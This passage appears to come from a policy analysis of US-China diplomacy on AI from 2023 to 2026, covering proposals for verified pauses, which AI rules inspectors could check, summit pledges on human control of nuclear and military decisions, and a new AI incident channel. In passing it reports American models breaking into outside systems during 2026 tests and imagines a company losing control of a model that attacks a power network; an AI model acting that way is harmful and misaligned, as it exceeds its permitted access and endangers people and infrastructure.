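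These numbers are based on invented values for risks and costs, so they are not a forecast. The direction of the result is more reliable, and it is a problem for "Plan A", the AI Futures Project's proposal for a verified pause from 2035 to 2040. Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed would cap chip production, which would directly limit the growth that drives Gan's result.

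Gan also finds that a pause is harder to sustain between countries of nearly equal strength. A follower with as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, so deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The Cold War, however, suggests that rivals accept limits more readily when they are equal. An American lead may therefore make an agreement safer for Washington but less attractive to Beijing.

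Governments can build the tools for verification before they decide whether to use them. IFP, an American think tank, recommends using talks with China to draft joint guidelines on the risks of automated AI research and to prepare verification measures. *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025) suggests bringing more technical experts into unofficial meetings, with help from the American laboratories that worked on nuclear monitoring. This preparation would cost little and would show whether inspectors could carry out the checks that the proposals assume.

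### Banning a use or limiting a capability

Whether inspectors can check a rule depends largely on whether it limits what a country has or what it does with it.

| Rule | What a rival would have to see | Can it check? |
|---|---|---|
| No training run above a set size | Chips, power and network traffic | Mostly, while the forbidden run is still large |
| No publication of the strongest models | The published models | Yes, but only after the damage |
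| No research on self-improving AI | Researchers' work and experiments | Poorly |
| No uncrewed craft close to the other side's ships | Movements at sea | Yes |
| No AI in the decision to launch nuclear weapons | Command software and procedures | No |

A ban on publishing the weights of the strongest models would resemble the partial test ban of 1963 in that anyone could see a violation. But nobody can recall weights once others have copied them, and the ban would not stop either government from using such models in secret.

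*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) suggests that limits on computing power might work for military AI. This rests on the untested assumption that risk rises with computing power more closely in military AI than in other AI. Such limits could apply to large models that plan campaigns, but they would not cover software that recognises ships from a drone, which a developer can train on very few chips.

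Vaynman and Volpe propose making military AI easier to recognise. Leading states and companies would form an "AI cartel" and give military systems distinct hardware, digital marks or safety procedures. They point out that the United States and the Soviet Union once launched satellites and nuclear missiles from similar sites. Both countries later moved the missiles into silos for protection and left the space rockets above ground, which unintentionally made the two easier to tell apart. A digital mark would be less reliable than a silo, since a government that wanted to conceal a military system could leave it off.

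A ban on AI in launch decisions is the most popular of these rules and the hardest to check. Inspectors would need to see how orders travel from a leader to the weapons, which an attacker would also want to know. Even if a government allowed this, it could change the software the day after an inspection. It could also keep a person formally in charge who relied on a machine's advice.

The ban may still hold because each government has its own reasons to keep control of its weapons. A secret automatic launch system also cannot deter an enemy that doesn't know about it, so cheating is less tempting than it was with biological weapons. But the Soviet Union built Perimeter as insurance against losing its leaders and did not publicly announce it, so a government may want such a system even when it deters nobody.

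## What Washington and Beijing have agreed on AI, 2023–2026

In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, though neither government can inspect the other's command systems. The pledge followed a year of otherwise disappointing talks about AI. In 2026 the two governments added a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. An American official also described a broader promise about military decisions, but his account is so far the only evidence of it.

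### Woodside, Geneva and Lima

President Joe Biden and Xi met in Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023. According to the American account, they affirmed the need to "address the risks of advanced AI systems and improve AI safety" through government talks. The Chinese list of results recorded only that the two governments would set up a dialogue on AI, without specifying what it would cover. The two presidents also restored the military contacts that China had cut off in August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan.

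The only round of talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. White House and State Department officials led the American side and wanted to discuss the risks of advanced AI. Yang Tao, who led the Chinese delegation, was a foreign ministry specialist in relations with North America, not in technology. In separate statements afterwards, the Americans said they had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese said they had protested against American restrictions on their AI industry. In August the two governments agreed to plan a second round, but it had not taken place when Biden left office.

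The Geneva talks disappointed partly because each side's main complaint was about something the other would not discuss giving up. Washington meant its chip controls to keep China behind, so it could not trade them for safety talks. Beijing had little reason to explain its own AI risks to a government trying to slow its progress.

Biden and Xi went further in Lima on 16 November 2024, when they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Chinese summary of the meeting made the same point, which is unusual among the agreements of this period. The two leaders also said that both countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly.

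### What the two countries signed elsewhere

The United States and China had been dealing with military AI at the same time in wider forums, mainly the United Nations and the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits, which the Netherlands and South Korea started in 2023.

| Document | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| REAIM call to action, The Hague, February 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
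| Political Declaration on military AI, 2023 | Wrote it | Did not endorse |
| UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, December 2023 | Voted for | Abstained |
| REAIM blueprint, Seoul, September 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| REAIM document, A Coruña, February 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

More than 50 countries have endorsed the Political Declaration, a set of voluntary commitments with no inspections or penalties. Among other things, they promise to test military AI thoroughly, train the people who use it, have senior officials oversee important systems, and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The first American draft also called for human control over nuclear weapons, but Washington dropped that clause before other countries signed.

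The clause returned in the Seoul blueprint, which asked for human control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions about nuclear weapons. China declined to endorse the blueprint but two months later accepted the Lima wording, which covers only the decision itself. A government could comply with the Lima statement while letting software detect an apparent attack, estimate its size and recommend a reply, as long as a person gave the order. Most of the danger from false alarms and automation bias arises before the order.

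Washington had also lost interest by the third REAIM summit, held in Spain in February 2026, where only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed the final document. Its position had begun to change a year earlier, when China signed the declaration of an international AI summit in Paris and the United States refused.

The new Trump administration held no formal AI talks with China in 2025. Trump and Xi met in South Korea that October, but they mainly negotiated a truce in their trade war.

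### Beijing and Washington, 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) thought the visit had helped bring AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for talks between the two countries. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, American specialists and others were more guarded, describing the promise of the new channels as uncertain.

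The presidents agreed on a new description of their relationship, but the two governments word it differently. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) calls it "a constructive relationship of strategic stability on the basis of fairness and reciprocity". When China repeated the phrase in September, it gave the basis as "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". The added word matters because Chinese officials often use "respect" to mean that Washington should not interfere over Taiwan or Communist Party rule.

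The term "strategic stability" can also mislead. American specialists normally use it for a nuclear balance in which neither side has reason to strike first or engage in an arms race. In September, Xi used it to describe a relationship in which cooperation is "the mainstay" and competition stays "within proper limits". China can agree to stability in that sense without discussing its nuclear forces.

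The AI agreement took shape in New York on 20 September, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng for trade talks. The Chinese account, carried in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), mentions AI in a single sentence. The Americans had proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threatened national security. Bessent said it was important to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers, according to Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*

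Xi then visited the White House, and each government published its own list of results. The White House released *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs released *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026).

| | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
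| Their status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| The channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The texts are similar enough to suggest that officials negotiated them together. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House also said the two leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. But the Chinese ministry did not use the term. The two governments could also disagree about what the dialogue covers, since "super intelligence" might mean every AI product or only systems far beyond today's.

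Xi's remarks were broader than the agreed text. In *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), the Chinese foreign ministry quoted him as saying that "AI must be kept under human control", but presented this as his view, not a joint commitment. He also said the two countries should draw on each other's strengths, "not guard against each other". This politely restated China's earlier complaint in Geneva about chip controls.

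Trump was reluctant to add guardrails that might make the United States lose its lead. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, supported the dialogue but warned that it must not "drift toward global governance", according to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Beijing called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). China wants international rules partly because they might restrain the United States as the leader in AI, which is also why Washington resists them.

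### What counts as an incident

Bessent explained the dialogue most fully in a speech on 10 November, covered by The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He wanted the dialogue to guard against shared risks and prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected officials to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of them. The channel would let each government alert the other directly to serious incidents.

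Neither government has defined what counts as an incident. Berkowitz notes that it is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. By contrast, the 1971 Soviet-American agreement on nuclear accidents required each government to notify the other at once of any unexplained event that might set off a nuclear weapon, and of unidentified objects detected by its missile-warning systems if these could create a risk of war.

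A definition matters because, once a channel exists, each side can also draw conclusions from the other's silence. Suppose an AI system breaks into an American power company's network, and officials in Washington think there is a 30 per cent chance that China did it deliberately. Beijing then sends a message saying that a Chinese company lost control of a model. How much this should reassure Washington depends on how likely China would be to send the same message if the attack were deliberate.

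| How often China would report an accident | Chance of a deliberate attack if a message arrives | Chance if no message arrives |
|---|---|---|
| After 90% of real accidents and 60% of deliberate attacks | 22% | 63% |
| After 90% of real accidents and 10% of deliberate attacks | 5% | 79% |

These numbers are invented, but they show that the channel works best when false messages are rare. Including details that the other side's engineers can check would help keep them rare. The numbers also show that the more Washington trusts the channel, the more suspicious it becomes when no message arrives. If Chinese officials thought the break-in too minor to report, or did not yet know about it, Washington could mistake their silence for guilt.

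Governments may well be the last to learn of an AI incident. The American models that broke into outside systems during tests in 2026 belonged to private companies, which had to discover what had happened before anyone could pass on a warning. A Chinese company might hesitate to tell its government that it had lost control of a model, and an American one might worry about lawsuits. For the channel to work, each country therefore needs rules on what companies must report and how fast.

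The two governments have also not settled who will answer the AI channel. Bessent and He Lifeng are economic officials, whereas diplomats and national security staff conducted the Geneva talks. The Chinese foreign ministry said in September that the two militaries would also conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". If a military drone malfunctioned near Taiwan, officials might not know whether to use the AI channel, the military one or both. The United States and the Soviet Union solved a similar problem in 1987 by agreeing to open nuclear risk reduction centres, staffed day and night.

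Some commentators have compared the AI channel to the hotline of 1963. A crisis involving AI could put the channel at greater risk, because the incident might be a cyberattack that disables or imitates it. The Institute for Security and Technology, a Californian think tank, has proposed a crisis system called CATALINK, meant to keep working when ordinary networks fail. Its designers had nuclear crises in mind, but an AI channel would need the same protection.

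### Shenzhen and the pledge on military decisions

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), they agreed to draw up an action plan for their new relationship. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had also agreed on military AI.

AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent describing the agreement in three ways. He first said "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Later he said "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

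These are different promises. Taken literally, the first would cover the automatic defences on both navies' warships, which may need to fire at an incoming missile before a sailor can react. The last would cover very little, because a general's order to start an operation would count as human involvement, even if thousands of drones then chose their own targets. It is hard to imagine either government planning to start a major operation without anyone's approval.

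The word "involved" is weak in all three versions. People were involved in choosing the targets in Iran, including the school in Minab, and some of them had trusted the software to catch outdated information. A stronger promise would specify what the person has to know, how much time they have and whether they can refuse.

China has not publicly confirmed Bessent's account. Xinhua's Russian-language report of the meeting quotes Xi saying that the two countries should prevent AI risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. That passage is about AI in general and does not mention military decisions. Xi had said nearly the same thing in September, when nobody described it as a military agreement. Bessent may have been reporting a private understanding, or he may have read a promise into Xi's usual wording. Nine days after the summit, neither side had explained how the understanding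 would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

It is also unclear whether the exchange due by November took place as planned. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, and the presidents talked about AI there. But AsiaOne's account of his remarks afterwards does not mention a separate session of officials, a list of participants or a date for the next session. If the presidents' conversation counted as the exchange, the dialogue has not yet become the regular working meeting that both governments announced.

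### Confidence-building measures

Political scientist Erica Lonergan argues that the September agreement makes most sense as a set of confidence-building measures, not as arms control. It does not restrain either country's AI development or change the balance between them, and it has no verification or enforcement mechanisms.

This distinction answers the common criticism that the dialogue fails because it leaves the AI race untouched. The dialogue should reduce the chance that one government misreads an accident, a test or a new deployment by the other; nobody designed it to slow the race. In the threshold model, it might lower *q*, the estimated chance of attack, but it does not make retaliation more certain.

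The nuclear pledge from Lima and the Shenzhen pledge as Bessent describes it fit the category less neatly, because both concern how a country may use AI, which arms control could cover. But they lack most of what would make them arms control agreements. The Lima pledge is a sentence in two summit summaries, and the pledge Bessent describes has no published text. Neither includes a way for a government to show that it is complying.

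A confidence-building measure can work without verification only if both sides benefit from using it. Lonergan finds some common ground in a 2021 position paper in which China warned, much as American officials have, that military AI could deepen "strategic miscalculation" and escalate conflicts. But Chinese leaders also see AI as a possible threat to Communist Party rule, so they may want to use an incident channel for politically dangerous content as well as for runaway software. Washington would probably refuse to treat criticism of the party as a security incident.

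### The case for the talks and the case against

The strongest evidence against the talks is how China has treated earlier channels. China suspended military talks after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022. When an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Chinese defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart, although their ministries had been linked by telephone since 2008. In July 2024, China suspended talks on nuclear arms control because of American arms sales to Taiwan. Chinese leaders have often treated contact as a reward for good behaviour by Washington, while Americans tend to want it most when relations are worst.

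The closest precedent is also discouraging. In September 2015 Presidents Barack Obama and Xi promised that their governments would not steal trade secrets through hacking, and they set up a regular dialogue on cybercrime with its own hotline. Security companies saw fewer Chinese intrusions for a while, though the decline had started before the agreement. By 2018 American officials were saying that China had broken its promise. The hotline could not have prevented this, because the hacking was deliberate. An AI channel will be equally useless against deliberate attacks, and a guilty government may use it to deny them.

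Supporters have a more modest aim. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the September summit's emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management could make stability "more durable and institutionalized". The same report, ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026), found no major breakthroughs and called the Chinese statement light on details. Both judgements are fair, because most of the value of such a mechanism comes from officials learning whom to call and what the other side means by its terms, which takes years.

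Graham Webster and Ryan Hass, a former White House official, had urged the two governments in a 2024 piece for the Brookings Institution to set aside topics on which progress was unlikely. The Geneva talks went badly partly because the governments did not do this. Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run an unofficial dialogue on AI and security since 2019, in which Americans and Chinese have worked together on definitions and possible limits. The dialogue suggests that the two sides can discuss AI in detail when nobody is negotiating over chips, but it is less clear that officials, who are responsible for chip policy, can do the same.

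The Lima pledge is a fair test of both views. It changed nothing that outsiders can observe in either country's nuclear forces, and it probably repeated what both already intended. But China had refused similar language at a larger conference in Seoul only two months before, so the presidents' talks achieved something the conference had not. The statement also has the small but real benefit of giving Chinese diplomats and generals an official position to defend if someone later proposes automating more of the launch process.

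A channel costs little, so even a small reduction in the risk of war would justify it. It could do harm mainly by encouraging false confidence. Leaders who believed they had an agreement on human control might take less care to find out what the other side's systems actually do. Publishing the limits of the agreement would reduce that risk, and so would an early exercise in which each government sends a practice alert and times the reply.

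### Competition in the same months

Each important round of talks came close to a new step in the technological competition.

| Talks | Competitive step |
|---|---|
| Woodside, November 2023 | Four weeks earlier, the United States tightened its controls on AI chips |
| Geneva, May 2024 | On the same day, it announced higher tariffs on Chinese semiconductors and electric cars |
| Lima, November 2024 | Sixteen days later, it restricted advanced memory chips for AI; China then banned exports of several metals used in electronics to the United States |
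| Washington, September 2026 | Sixteen days earlier, American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models through distillation |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Three days earlier, the United States further restricted China's access to advanced chips |

The Shenzhen restrictions also covered chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese companies can rent computing power. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, describes the presidents holding hands and briefly hugging while the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved. On 20 November, Bessent said the pledge on military decisions had nothing to do with competition, and that a continued American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

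He is right that the two can coexist. The American and Soviet navies kept to their rules for encounters at sea while both governments went on building warships. But naval officers did not have to share anything valuable to stay out of each other's way. Under the AI dialogue, the two governments are supposed to compare methods for testing advanced models, and a good test can reveal a model's capabilities. American officials who think China is copying American models will hesitate to explain how they test them, and Chinese officials will hesitate to describe an accident if Washington might respond with another export control.

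China went ahead with the Shenzhen summit three days after the new chip restrictions, whereas in 2022 and 2024 it had suspended talks because of disputes over Taiwan. Beijing may now value the contact more, or it may only have wanted to avoid spoiling a conference it was hosting. Trump and Xi are due to hold their fourth meeting of 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they also have to settle the future of their tariff truce.
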